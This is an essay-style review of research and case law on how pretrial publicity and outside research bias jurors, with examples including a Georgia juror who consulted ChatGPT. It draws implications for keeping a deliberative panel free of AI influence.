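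In August 2026, Judge Jeannine Pratt refused to move Caleb Flynn's murder trial out of Miami County, Ohio, without first trying to seat a local jury. Flynn, a former *American Idol* contestant, had pleaded not guilty to murdering his wife. His lawyers argued that six months of news and social media had consumed the county. Court TV's *‘American Idol’ alum charged with wife’s murder loses fight to get his trial moved* (2026) reports that, to move the trial at that stage, Pratt required Flynn to show clearly that trying to seat a local jury would be futile. She left his lawyers free to ask again if jury selection ran into trouble. She also refused the prosecution's request to sequester the jury, because she thought repeated warnings to the jurors would be enough.

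Trying to seat a jury first takes little effort and sometimes settles whether the trial needs to move. But the method is partly circular, because the judge relies on questioning to reveal bias, and questioning is least reliable where people don't recognise or admit their bias. Curtner and Kassier therefore want judges to decide whether to presume prejudice before jury selection begins, ideally with the help of an opinion survey. In one Alaska case, such a survey persuaded a federal court to move the trial of a man accused of murder by mail bomb. A survey can compare the local population with people elsewhere, without asking anyone whether they can be fair. The organisers of an AI-free panel could use a similar survey, but recruiting elsewhere would help only if they could find a population that AI had influenced much less.

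### When questioning spreads information

Asking potential jurors what they know about a case can inform the others in the room. In *Doe v. Gipson* (5th Cir. 2026), a woman sued Mark Gipson in federal court in Texas for disclosing intimate images of her. During jury selection, the court asked all the potential jurors together whether anyone had read about the case. Number 47 replied that he had read a newspaper article in 2012, "when he was originally being charged". The others therefore heard that someone, apparently Gipson, had once faced criminal charges.

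The court told the group not to look up the case, and removed number 47 after he said he had formed an opinion. Gipson's lawyer asked for a mistrial, arguing that nothing could undo the damage. The court established that the article was about a different case and refused the request, because the remark was vague and the article was old. It also decided not to tell the group to disregard the remark, because that would have drawn more attention to it. The jury found Gipson liable, and in July 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal because Gipson had not shown that the remark had probably caused prejudice. That standard is reasonable for a stray comment, but the ruling does not establish that nobody was influenced.

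Judges can reduce this risk by questioning people one at a time, a practice The Jury Expert describes as increasingly routine in high-profile cases. Skilling's judge did this, but the potential jurors still talked while they waited. Juror 101 told him she had overheard other potential jurors that day saying that Skilling and Lay had $43 million for their defence, and an insurance policy as well. The judge had already told them not to discuss the case. A panel's organisers could avoid this problem by interviewing candidates separately before any of them meet.

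## The 1990 experiment on instructions, deliberation and delay

Questioning leaves some biased people on the jury, so courts also try to limit the harm from publicity jurors have already seen. The judge can tell jurors to ignore it, rely on them to correct one another during deliberation, or postpone the trial until their memory of it fades. In *Pretrial publicity, judicial remedies, and jury bias*, Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990) tested all three remedies in one experiment and found that only delay helped, and only against one kind of publicity.

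### What the mock jurors saw

The researchers recruited nearly 800 people, a large sample for the field. Of these, 617 were adults from the jury rolls and the rest were university students. The participants saw news coverage of a case and then watched a realistic film of a criminal trial.

Kramer and colleagues compared factual publicity, which gave incriminating information about the defendant, with emotional publicity, which was likely to arouse negative feelings whether or not it had any bearing on guilt. Wilson and Bornstein (1998), in *Methodological Considerations in Pretrial Publicity Research*, give a reported confession as an example of the factual kind and a detailed description of a brutal rape as an example of the emotional kind. They say Kramer and colleagues were the only researchers until then to confirm that their emotional material provoked an emotional reaction and their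 factual material didn't.

The judge's instructions did not reduce the effect of either factual or emotional publicity, and deliberation made the bias stronger. A delay of about twelve days between the news and the trial countered the effect of factual publicity but not that of emotional publicity.

### How deliberation can magnify a small bias

The deliberation result is surprising because jurors are supposed to correct one another. If one brings up a newspaper story, another can object that nobody proved it in court. But deliberation also tends to turn a majority into a unanimous verdict, and a slight lean among individual jurors can leave far more juries with a majority on one side than on the other.

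Suppose that each exposed juror has a 58% chance of favouring conviction when deliberations start, and each unexposed juror a 42% chance, as the meta-analyses suggest for a close case. Suppose also that the initial majority on a jury of twelve always prevails. Excluding juries that start out split six to six, about 76% of exposed juries would convict, compared with 24% of unexposed ones. The 16-point gap between individuals would grow to more than 50 points between juries. The true increase would be smaller, because initial majorities don't always prevail in real juries.

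By the same arithmetic, deliberation almost eliminates the gap between exposed and unexposed groups when the evidence is overwhelming. If 90% of exposed jurors and 80% of unexposed jurors favour conviction, nearly every jury in both groups convicts. Kerr and other colleagues reported in 1991 that deliberation increased the bias in moderately strong cases and reduced it in lopsided ones, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Bakhshay, Daftary-Kapur and colleagues, 2021). Seven researchers filed the brief at the Supreme Court in support of the Boston Marathon bomber.

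Amplification may also explain why publicity affected the juries' verdicts in the 1990 experiment when, as Wilson and Bornstein report, individual jurors' ratings showed no effect once they had watched the trial. A bias too small to detect in those ratings could still have changed which side started with a majority. If so, the experiment is a poor test of whether instructions help individuals, since any reduction in their bias would not have shown up in the ratings. It is better evidence that instructions did not protect the juries' verdicts.

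Palo Alto University reports that in later experiments, the effect of deliberation depended on the slant of the publicity and on who else was on the jury.

### Whether waiting helps

Judges who grant a continuance assume that most coverage appears around the crime and the arrest and that its influence then wears off. The 1990 experiment gives this assumption some support. People forget details, and a juror who no longer remembers an incriminating fact can't easily use it. But feelings seem to last longer, since Kramer and colleagues found that the negative emotions of people who had seen the emotional publicity stayed about the same over the twelve days.

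Emotion may not be the reason the effect of the emotional publicity lasted. Wilson and Bornstein point out that the emotional material in the 1990 experiment was longer and more detailed than the factual material. Jurors might have remembered it better because they had seen more of it.

Their own experiment removed that difference. They wrote one emotional and one factual article about a woman who had stabbed her mother to death, each with eight damaging items. Readers in a pilot test gave the same average rating of guilt for both articles, 7.45 on a nine-point scale, but found the emotional one more arousing. Another 88 students read or watched one of these reports or a neutral one, then watched a two-hour recording of the trial and had to choose between murder and manslaughter. Murder was the choice of 80% of those who got the emotional version, 67% of those who got the factual version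 and 39% of those who got the neutral one.

The difference between 80% and 67% was not statistically significant, but with about 30 students in each group, its margin of error is more than 20 points, so emotional publicity could still be considerably worse. Because the students saw the trial straight after the news, the experiment also did not test whether the effect of the emotional version would have lasted longer.

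Little other research has examined delay, and Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, writing in The Jury Expert (2014), describe the work on how long publicity effects last as limited. A 1986 study by Davis looked at the timing of the trial, but Wilson and Bornstein list it among the studies that found no prejudicial effect of publicity, so it can't show whether delay reduces such an effect. The first meta-analysis of publicity found larger effects after longer delays, but other features of the studies may explain this. Measuring forgetting requires knowing how long it has been since people last heard of a case, and hardly any of this research separates that from the time since they first heard of it.

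Twelve days is also much shorter than the months or years that defendants usually wait. A longer delay might weaken the effect of emotional publicity too. It might also do harm if people forget where they learned something sooner than they forget the thing itself, because a juror who recalls reading a rumour in a tabloid has at least some chance of setting it aside.

The organisers of an AI-free panel could copy the remedy by asking members to stop using chatbots for a few weeks before they meet. That might keep a member from repeating a specific false claim in discussion. It seems less likely to reverse changes in values, because the moral judgments that a chatbot shifted in Teng and colleagues' study were still different after two weeks, slightly longer than the delay in the 1990 experiment.

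### What happens when a judge says to disregard something

Judges tell jurors to disregard news coverage, and they give the same instruction when a witness blurts out an inadmissible remark. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* points out that appeals courts repeatedly accept this instruction as enough to protect the defendant's rights.

*Pretrial Publicity And It's Role In The Polarization Of Opinion* (Bayles, 1997) describes an early experiment that Padawer-Singer and Barton published in 1975. Ten mock juries listened to a three-hour recording of a trial. Half had read neutral reports, and the other half had read reports that mentioned a confession and a criminal record. A judge told them to ignore what they had read, but the conviction rate was 78% among those who had seen the damaging reports and 55% among the rest.

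Every jury heard the instruction, so the 23-point gap shows that it did not remove the bias, but not whether it reduced the bias. The sample is also very small, because jurors who deliberate together influence one another and each of the ten juries therefore counts as a single result.

Inadmissible evidence has been studied far more. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructing jurors to ignore it did not effectively eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply more when the judge gives a reason for excluding the evidence.

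The legal scholar David Sklansky argues that these instructions probably work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others. The findings of Steblay and colleagues are compatible with this view, since instructions can reduce a bias without eliminating it. A judge in the middle of a trial may have nothing better available, but instructions are less adequate for the organisers of an AI-free panel, because even a small remaining bias can spoil their comparison.

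Instructions to disregard publicity are also harder to follow than those in most of these studies. A judge who strikes an answer from the record can identify the forbidden sentence seconds after the jurors heard it. But jurors exposed to publicity may have read dozens of reports weeks earlier, and the judge often does not know what was in them. An instruction to disregard whatever they had learned from AI would be even harder for panellists to follow, because they would not know what it covered.

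Some courts now try to educate jurors about bias in general instead. In 2022 Jones and colleagues tested a court's educational video with mock jurors who had seen publicity about a case. About nine days later, the video had not reduced the effect of the publicity. A juror who learns that bias exists still doesn't learn which of their own impressions to distrust. The result fits the research on voir dire, in which people who said they could be fair were still biased.

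### Why instructions fail

When Kerr reviewed the field in 1994, there was much less direct evidence on why publicity biases jurors than on whether it does. Psychologists have since learned a good deal about why. A juror might read, a month before a trial, that the defendant confessed to a friend. Even if the judge excludes the confession and the juror sincerely wants to obey, having read about it can still bias the juror in several ways, beginning well before the judge speaks.

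#### A first impression outlasts its evidence

Jurors who set aside a fact they read in the article may still keep the impression of the defendant it gave them. Lee Ross and two colleagues showed this in 1975 by asking students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some students they had done well and others they had done badly, then revealed that the scores were invented. Students given good scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students given bad scores did. The students had presumably thought of reasons for their success or failure, and they still believed those reasons after the correction.

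An emotional reaction can last in a similar way. Bakhshay and colleagues describe a 2003 study of 50 mock jurors who had been exposed to extensive publicity about a real fraud case. The researchers asked the jurors what they remembered of the coverage, then showed them a realistic reconstruction of the trial. Jurors whose memories included emotion or opinion, such as that the defendants were "ruthless con-artists", favoured the prosecution more and were more confident of guilt. Those who recalled only neutral facts showed no such tendency.

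Nobody assigned these people to feel angry, so they may have been harsher to begin with, and that may have shaped how they remembered the coverage. In a 2014 study that Bakhshay and colleagues also describe, researchers controlled what over 300 people read about a French criminal trial. An article that simply named the defendants as guilty led readers to judge them guilty. An article that told the story of the crime did too, but it also aroused anger and produced more guilty judgments. The readers did not see a trial, which would probably have weakened the effect.

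#### Later evidence bends to fit

The juror already leans towards guilt when the trial begins, which leads to predecisional distortion, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of whichever side is already ahead in one's mind. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo found this tendency in prospective jurors in 2001. In 2004, Lorraine Hope and colleagues found that people who had seen publicity against a defendant were more likely than others to think the prosecution was ahead during a mock trial.

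The distortion also appears in deliberations. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), Ruva and LeVasseur analysed 30 mock-jury deliberations. Jurors who had seen publicity against the defendant were more likely than unexposed jurors to discuss ambiguous facts in a way that supported the prosecution, and rarely used them to support the defence.

This seems to be the most serious problem for instructions. The juror can disregard the confession and still convict because of it. The juror may properly rely on the nervous witness and the gap in the alibi, but they look so damning only because the juror already thought the defendant had confessed. An order to ignore the newspaper does not correct the juror's misreading of the testimony.

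#### The source fades

The juror may also forget that the confession came from a newspaper. Ruva and McEvoy found in 2008 that mock jurors mistakenly attributed facts from publicity to the trial, often with high confidence, even when they remembered the facts well. A juror who makes this mistake can use the forbidden fact while believing they are following the instruction.

People seem prone to such errors partly because they remember a trial as a story. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie asked people to talk through their reasoning about a mock trial and found that they arranged the evidence into a narrative, filling gaps with information that nobody had presented. A detail from the news can fill such a gap well, and once it is there, nothing in the story shows that it came from outside the trial.

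According to Bakhshay and colleagues, 124 people in a 2020 experiment by Thorley and colleagues watched a murder trial. Some then read a transcript of a jury's deliberations containing six false statements that favoured the prosecution. These readers remembered 31% of the false statements, or about two each, as having come from the trial. Those who made the most mistakes were the most likely to convict. The mistakes may have caused the convictions, but people who already thought the defendant guilty may also have found the false statements easier to believe.

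The false statements in this experiment came from other jurors, not the press. A panellist who repeats something from a chatbot could therefore plant it in the memory of another panellist who has never used one.

#### Trying not to think of it

Finally, the judge's order draws attention to what it forbids. In a 1987 experiment, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear and to ring a bell whenever they did. The participants rang it repeatedly. When the researchers then allowed them to think about the bear, they thought about it more than people who had been free to do so from the start. One explanation is that suppressing a thought requires checking for it, which keeps it in mind.

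Instructions to disregard information have backfired in a similar way in some jury experiments. In the 1950s, the University of Chicago's jury project found that mock jurors awarded an average of $37,000 in damages when they heard that the defendant was insured, and $46,000 when the judge also told them to disregard the insurance. Bayles cites a 1972 experiment by Doob and Kirschenbaum in which an instruction to ignore a defendant's criminal record made the record more damaging.

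These results don't prove that jurors were struggling with unwanted thoughts. Some people resist being told what they may consider. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* offers another possible explanation, that jurors give testimony more importance when a lawyer objects to it because they see that the lawyer is worried about it.

Instructions do not normally backfire, either. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) quotes a review from 2000 in which Joel Lieberman and Jamie Arndt judged instructions to be "relatively ineffective" at best and to backfire at worst. In the 1990 experiment, the instructions merely failed to help. Suppression is therefore probably a smaller part of the problem than distortion or confusion about sources, which can mislead a juror who isn't trying to suppress anything.

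### Making jurors suspicious

Steven Fein, Allison McCloskey and Thomas Tomlinson found an exception in 1997. Their mock jurors read incriminating publicity about a defendant before reading about his trial. An instruction to ignore the publicity did not stop it from influencing their verdicts, but jurors who also had reason to suspect the motives of whoever put the information in the press discounted it. A second experiment, with inadmissible testimony in place of publicity, had similar results.

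Suspicion may work because jurors already want to reach the right verdict. A juror who thinks a reported confession is true has a good reason to use it, whatever the judge says. If the juror suspects that the police leaked a misleading version to pressure the defendant, ignoring it becomes the sensible way to find the truth. The same year, Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers reported that their mock jurors disregarded evidence when the judge excluded it as unreliable, but not when the judge excluded it on a legal technicality.

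The finding has held up reasonably well as a general principle, since Steblay and colleagues also concluded that giving jurors a reason may increase compliance. The evidence that it works against pretrial publicity is much weaker, because direct replications are hard to find and the case still rests largely on the original experiments. The results of Jones and colleagues' video do not contradict those experiments, because a general lesson about bias gives jurors no grounds for doubting a particular story, but they suggest that a vague warning is not enough.

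Courts would also have trouble using the method. A judge can hardly tell jurors that the police leaked a story for tactical reasons unless there is evidence of it, and a defence lawyer who makes the accusation has to bring up the story again. Suspicion can lead jurors to reject true information. This matters less in a trial, where jurors are supposed to disregard outside information whether or not it is accurate.

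Misplaced suspicion would itself bias a panel meant to check conclusions that people reach with AI help. Suppose a chatbot had given a panellist a sound argument about the treatment of animals. If the organisers had made the panellist suspicious of everything from AI, the panellist might reject the argument because of its source. The panel would then disagree with the AI-assisted group for a reason unrelated to animals.

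## Mock juries that mix exposed and unexposed jurors

In most experiments on publicity and deliberation, every member of a mock jury has seen the same news. Deliberation in these juries often preserves or strengthens the bias, as in the 1990 experiment. Real juries are usually more varied. Screening misses some biased people, so a judge has to hope that a few exposed jurors will do little harm among unexposed ones. Christine Ruva, a psychologist at the University of South Florida, has tested juries that mix the two. In her experiments, unexposed jurors often took on the bias of the exposed jurors, but about half of each mixed jury had been exposed, far more than the few that screening might miss.

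### Unexposed jurors who took on the bias

Ruva and Guenther (2017), in *Keep your Bias to Yourself*, studied 648 students who read news stories and, about a week later, watched the trial of a woman accused of murdering her husband. Each student had read stories that made the defendant look bad, stories that made the victim look bad, or unrelated stories. The students then deliberated in 126 juries of four to six people. Everyone on a "pure" jury had read the same kind of story, while "mixed" juries were split about evenly between two kinds.

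According to Palo Alto University's summary, 68% of jurors who had read stories against the defendant wanted to convict her before they deliberated, and 74% of those who had read stories against the victim wanted to acquit. Juries that mixed unexposed jurors with people who had read stories against the defendant judged her much as juries made up entirely of such readers did. "They didn't correct the bias, they took it on," Ruva said in USF Sarasota-Manatee's *Bias by design*.

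The similarity between the two kinds of jury is weak evidence by itself, because with only about 21 juries of each composition, a gap of 20 points could easily have gone undetected. Better evidence that the bias spread comes from the unexposed jurors on mixed juries, who gave higher ratings of guilt after deliberating than unexposed jurors who had deliberated among themselves. Ruva and Guenther acknowledge that some of them may only have been going along with the group.

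### A second experiment, with a shift towards leniency

Ruva and Coy (2020), in *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, repeated the design with 495 students in 96 juries and a different case. Debra Cummings, a babysitter, was on trial for murdering a nine-month-old boy. She was acquitted at a retrial in 1994. A third of the students read nothing about the case. The others read six news articles and watched 21 minutes of footage from the real trial a week later. The articles against the defence reported that another child had died in Cummings's care. The articles against the prosecution cast suspicion on the boy's parents by suggesting that they had criminal pasts and had shown little concern about his injuries.

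The verdicts appear in the University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt*. Juries whose members had all read the articles against the prosecution acquitted every time. Juries whose members had all read the articles against Cummings convicted in only 38% of cases, or about six out of 16, and Ruva and Coy found no sign of bias in those verdicts.

Before deliberating, jurors who had read articles against Cummings were the most likely to convict her. Deliberation made them more lenient on both pure and mixed juries. Unexposed jurors also moved towards acquittal, and afterwards the two groups' votes no longer differed significantly. Ruva and Coy attribute the shift to discussion reminding jurors of the reasonable-doubt standard and the duty to protect defendants. Research on jury votes fits this explanation. *Jury Decision Making*, a review of 206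 studies of deliberating juries by Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), covers one study in which two-thirds majorities for acquittal prevailed much more often than two-thirds majorities for conviction.

The leniency shift did not correct the jurors' biased view of the evidence. Jurors on pure juries who had read articles against Cummings ended up with more biased opinions of how credible she and the parents were than similar readers on mixed juries. A panel discussing a moral or political question would lack even the partial protection of a leniency shift, because its members have no rule to favour one answer when in doubt.

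Bias did spread in this experiment, but it spread from jurors who had read articles against the prosecution. Among unexposed jurors, 81% of those who deliberated with these readers voted to acquit, while 38% of those who deliberated with readers of articles against Cummings voted to convict. The university's release describes these jurors as "swayed", but it gives no figure for unexposed jurors who deliberated only with one another, so we can't tell from either percentage how many people changed their minds.

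In both experiments, bias passed to unexposed jurors, but in the first it was bias against the defendant and in the second it was bias in her favour. The difference could come from the cases, since the articles about the boy's parents offered a complete alternative story of his death. It could also be partly chance, because each experiment compared several kinds of jury on several measures. The jurors in both experiments were students, and those in the second had only 25 minutes to deliberate. The results are good enough to reject the assumption that unexposed members reliably correct exposed ones, but not to predict what a particular group will do.

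### How the bias spreads

Exposed jurors could influence the others by repeating what they read in the news, though the others could then at least object. Ruva, Diaz Ortega and O'Grady (2022), in *What Drives a Jury's Deliberation?*, looked for this in 63 deliberations, apparently half of those recorded for the 2017 experiment. Jurors did bring up the publicity, and mixing exposed with unexposed jurors made no difference to how often anyone corrected it or how well the corrections worked.

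The main but less visible route was the slanted way exposed jurors discussed the trial evidence, which statistically accounted for the spread of bias against the defendant to unexposed jurors. The analysis can't prove that the slant caused the spread, because nobody assigned juries to talk in a particular way. But it fits the earlier finding that publicity distorts how jurors interpret testimony. A juror who has read that the defendant is violent may sincerely argue, entirely from the evidence, that her account sounds rehearsed. Unexposed jurors have no reason to discount this argument, since it doesn't mention the publicity.

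An AI-free panel could have the same problem. A rule against quoting chatbots would stop a member from saying "the AI told me", but not from stressing considerations that a chatbot had made seem important.

### When opposite slants cancel

If bias spreads, organisers might try to balance it by seating people with opposite biases. Ruva and Guenther found some support for this. Juries whose members had read stories with different slants could reach less biased decisions than juries whose members had all read the same slant. Among students who had read stories against the victim, 84% favoured acquittal after deliberating on single-slant juries, compared with 64% on mixed ones.

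Mixing jurors balanced only their conclusions. Deliberating with people who had a different bias had little or no effect on how jurors interpreted the evidence, and it did not reduce the number of facts from the news that they wrongly remembered as coming from the trial. A jury could therefore reach a reasonable verdict while half its members misread the testimony in one direction and half in the other. That may be acceptable in a court, but it is worse for a panel, whose reasoning matters as well as its conclusions.

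The same juror can also read opposite slants. In *Exposure to Both Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity* (Ruva, Dickman and Mayes, 2014), mock jurors read eight news stories over 10 to 12 days. Some read only stories against the defendant, only stories in the defendant's favour, or only unrelated ones. Others read both slants, either alternating or with all the stories of one slant first. Reading both slants reduced or eliminated the bias in verdicts whatever the order, and these jurors voted much like those who had read unrelated stories. The order did affect their ratings of guilt. The bias shrank among jurors who had read the slants in two blocks, but those who had read them alternately leaned towards whichever slant they had read last.

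An earlier experiment with the same reading schedule had a less encouraging result. *Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors’ Decisions and Predecisional Distortion* (Ruva, Mayes and colleagues, 2012) found that people who read identical sets of positive and negative stories gave different verdicts depending on the order, and that the earlier stories had more influence. These jurors also reported, while still reading, which side was ahead. Taking a position so early might have made their first impressions harder to change, though the researchers did not test that.

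Balanced exposure thus seems to help on average, but its effects don't reliably cancel out. The researchers also had an advantage over any panel organiser, because they handed out equal numbers of articles with known slants. An organiser would have to learn from the candidates which way AI had pushed each of them, and how strongly, and most candidates don't know.

### False statements during deliberation

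Exposed jurors may also introduce factual errors. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments on this, both using written testimony about an alleged sexual assault.

In the first, 275 people each joined a chat room to discuss the case with two other jurors, whose answers the researchers had scripted. A moderator asked eight questions, and the scripted jurors answered four of them wrongly. For example, the complainant had known the defendant for four weeks, but in one version both scripted jurors said two weeks, which helped the prosecution, and in another both said six, which helped the defence. In a third version, they contradicted each other.

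Participants later attributed 27% of the false details to the trial when both scripted jurors had favoured the prosecution, compared with 13% when both had favoured the defence and 16% when the two had disagreed. Verdicts hardly changed, with about 88% of participants voting guilty before the discussion and 87% afterwards.

Only a third of the participants noticed nothing strange about the discussion. Of the rest, 14.5% of all participants thought the other jurors were simulated, 24% thought they were working for the researchers or had received a different version of the case, and 28% thought they themselves had misremembered the case. When the researchers kept only the 91 unsuspicious participants, the difference between groups in how many false details they mentioned in free recall disappeared completely. Agreement between the scripted jurors also no longer produced significantly more errors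 than disagreement on the test of where each detail came from.

Losing two-thirds of a sample can hide a real effect, so this does not prove that suspicion created the original results. But about 23% of the people who saw the scripted jurors contradict each other thought the discussion was simulated, roughly twice the share in either of the other groups. They may have rejected more of the false details because they didn't believe the jurors were real, rather than because the jurors disagreed. The finding that agreement makes false details more convincing is therefore shaky.

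The 28% who thought the others had misremembered, by contrast, had caught the errors, as an attentive juror should. Excluding them removes some of the people who were best at resisting misinformation, so the unsuspicious group is a poor guide to how a real jury would respond.

In the second experiment, Cullen and colleagues stopped using the chat room and had 339 people read a transcript of four jurors deliberating about a more ambiguous case. About two-thirds favoured conviction before reading it. Afterwards, 74.5% of those whose transcript contained false details favouring the prosecution voted guilty, compared with 49.4% of those whose transcript favoured the defence. A judge's warning that other jurors might misremember the facts made no difference, although only 6.5% of the people who received it mentioned it when summarising the judge's instructions.

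This 25-point gap is the strongest evidence in the paper that false statements can change verdicts, but the setting made this easy. Nobody in the transcript corrected a mistake, and the reader could not. Each of the four jurors made one false statement, all in the same direction, so the experiment shows what happens when a whole group errs together. Memory errors did not explain the change in verdicts, which suggests that a false detail can shift someone's view of a case even if they remember it came from another juror.

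Two experiments with AI address the question of a single source more directly. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), thousands of people spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. In some groups, a bot joined in at two, five and eight minutes with arguments that nobody had yet made. It widened the range of arguments, even in groups that knew it was an AI. A panellist who repeats arguments from a chatbot might well have a similar effect.

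AI can also influence a group whose members use it before they deliberate. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* reports on 391 groups of three. Groups whose members had first reflected with a chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than groups that had not reflected at all. The chatbot had instructions not to steer anyone. An AI-free panel would have to avoid both effects, even though they sound like improvements.

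### The chance that a group contains an exposed member

If each member of a group has a 5% chance of encountering AI-shaped information about the question during service, the chance that a group of n people contains at least one exposed member is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for a group of 12. The table also gives results for individual chances of 1% and 12%.

| Group size | 1% chance per member | 5% chance per member | 12% chance per member |
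|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| 24 | 21% | 71% | 95% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | More than 99% |

The two higher rates are realistic for jurors. Luft's *MoJ report* describes a survey of 668 jurors in England, in which 5% of those in ordinary cases and 12% of those in high-profile cases admitted looking online for reports of their own trial. For a 90% chance that none of 12 members is exposed, organisers would need to keep each member's chance of exposure below 1%.

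The formula assumes that one member's exposure is independent of another's, but people share meals, lifts and news sources, so exposure tends to cluster. Clustering makes a group less likely to be affected, but the effect on an affected group is worse because more of its members are exposed. If the 12 members travelled in six pairs and exposure always reached both people in a pair, the chance of any exposure would fall from 46% to 26%, but every affected group would have at least two exposed members.

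An exposed juror may also have no influence. Interviews with jurors from 225 real trials, reported by Devine and colleagues, indicate that the side with a majority on the first ballot won over 90% of the time, so a lone dissenter seldom prevails. The earlier calculation for a close case, which assumes that the initial majority always wins, gives a rough estimate of the effect on a jury of 12. One exposed juror raises the chance of a conviction from 24% to 28%, and six raise it to 50%.

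By this calculation, one exposed juror matters much less than six on a half-exposed jury of twelve. But the calculation includes only the juror's own vote, not any effect on how the other eleven see the evidence, which is how bias seems to have spread in Ruva's juries. No experiment described here measured that effect with one exposed juror among eleven unexposed ones.

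## Jurors who consult the internet and chatbots

Some jurors already know about a case from the news, and others look it up once they learn they may have to decide it. In June 2026, a prospective juror in a Georgia murder case asked ChatGPT about the case and told other people what it had produced. The judge had to dismiss the entire jury pool.

### Two trials halted on the same day

Prosecutors had charged Lacy Boles with murdering her husband, Daniel Akers, in December 2019, but she said he had killed himself. Jury selection began on June 15, 2026. According to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026), the court clerk told Judge Dean Bucci the next day that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the results with others awaiting voir dire. Bucci held the juror in contempt, released everyone else and moved the trial to November.

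A new jury began hearing the case on November 11. By then the defence was arguing that the shooting was an accident during a struggle, according to WSB-TV's *911 call, McDonald’s bag and a Swiffer* (2026). The jury convicted Boles of felony murder and aggravated assault on November 24, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Dallas woman convicted of killing husband after suicide claim* (2026).

One person's question to a chatbot delayed the trial by five months. Bucci could have asked everyone in the group what they had heard and kept those who had heard nothing, but he would have had to take their word for it. The federal court in *Doe v. Gipson* kept its jury pool after a man mentioned an old newspaper article, because the remark was vague. ChatGPT's answer to a direct question about Boles was probably more specific, though Court TV did not report the answer.

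This was prior exposure because the court had not yet selected any jurors. But the juror presumably had no reason to ask about Boles before being summoned, so a ban on research that begins when jurors take their oath would have come too late.

On the same Tuesday, a Los Angeles judge declared a mistrial in a civil case over a guard dog that attacked a housekeeper at the singer Chris Brown's home. Curcio (2026), in *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct*, reports that a juror had searched the internet despite the judge's warnings and shared the results with other jurors. Judge Huey Cotton had barred any mention of Brown's 2009 assault on the singer Rihanna and had dismissed prospective jurors who said knowing about it would stop them from being impartial. Curcio does not report what the juror found, but almost any search for Brown's name would bring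 up that assault.

Cotton immediately began choosing a new jury from a second pool the court had already assembled, and planned to restart the trial two days later. Having that pool ready made the breach far less disruptive than the one in Georgia.

In both cases, most of the harm came from the juror sharing the information with the rest of the jury, because a court can often replace one exposed juror with an alternate but not a whole jury. Sharing also makes a breach much easier to discover, and if either juror had kept quiet, the court might never have known.

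### Research during deliberations

Reports of jurors using chatbots during deliberations are harder to find. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026), an article for defence lawyers, said in June that nobody had yet reported a civil verdict overturned because a juror had used AI. It assumed that jurors had used AI without being caught. This seems likely, because courts have often discovered older kinds of juror research only by luck.

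The best-known example comes from the 2022 trial of Bruce Lehrmann, an Australian former political adviser accused of sexual assault. The judge had already urged the deliberating jury to keep trying for a verdict when a court officer tidying the jury room bumped a juror's folder and a research paper fell out. The ACT Supreme Court describes it in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lehrmann (No 5)* (2022) as an academic article about sexual assault. The judge had told the jurors at least 17 times not to do their own research, according to the news site Pedestrian.TV. She accepted that the paper might have done no harm, but discharged the whole jury rather than take the risk. The retrial never took place, because prosecutors dropped the charge that December out of concern for the complainant's health.

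Another Australian juror, a former teacher, went online one evening to find out why they had never needed the background check that New South Wales requires for work with children. The juror told the other jurors the next morning, and the foreperson sent the judge a note, which the High Court of Australia reproduces. State law required the judge to discharge the juror immediately, but the judge didn't. According to the NSW Bar Association's *Own inquiries by a juror*, the High Court allowed the appeal because of that delay. It upheld only the two guilty verdicts that the jury reached after the juror had gone.

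The Mississippi Court of Appeals (2025) describes a juror who contacted the defence lawyer after a conviction and reported that jurors had googled the sentence the defendant might receive and the term "depraved heart", which comes from the state's murder law. Jurors naturally wonder about such things, and a chatbot could answer either question in seconds.

Some jurors reveal their own conduct by posting about it online. In *State v. Serrano* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2026), a foreperson had filmed herself discussing the case on every day of the trial and posted the videos on TikTok after the jury convicted the defendant. The appeals court let the convictions stand. In a civil case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, an apparent juror wrote about the trial on Reddit the day after the verdict, and the losing side asked for a new trial, alleging that outside information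 had tainted the jury. Courts would have no such evidence about a juror who searched the internet at home and told nobody.

### How often jurors look things up

The most useful figures come from the English survey that Cheryl Thomas of University College London ran (published in 2010). In it, 5% of jurors in ordinary cases and 12% in high-profile ones admitted looking for reports of their trial, while 13% and 26% said they had seen such reports online. Some must have come across the reports by accident, but seeing a report is also easier to admit than looking for one.

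Thomas reported in 2013 that nearly a quarter of the jurors in a later study were unsure what they could do online. Jurors who do not realise they have broken a rule will not report it in a survey.

In their American surveys, Judge Amy St. Eve and colleagues instead asked jurors whether they had felt tempted to communicate about the case on social media. In results published in 2014, about 8% of 583 jurors said they had. This figure measures temptation, not how many jurors gave in to it or researched the case. Judges were also asking jurors whether they had obeyed judges, which is unlikely to produce many admissions even if the forms are anonymous.

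For these reasons, self-reports probably understate how much research jurors do. Jurors may also fear that confessing will lead to punishment or a challenge to the verdict. Both sets of surveys predate ChatGPT, which gave jurors an easier way to look things up. Half of Americans had used a chatbot by 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to the National Law Review. Nobody seems to have measured how many jurors use one to look things up during a trial.

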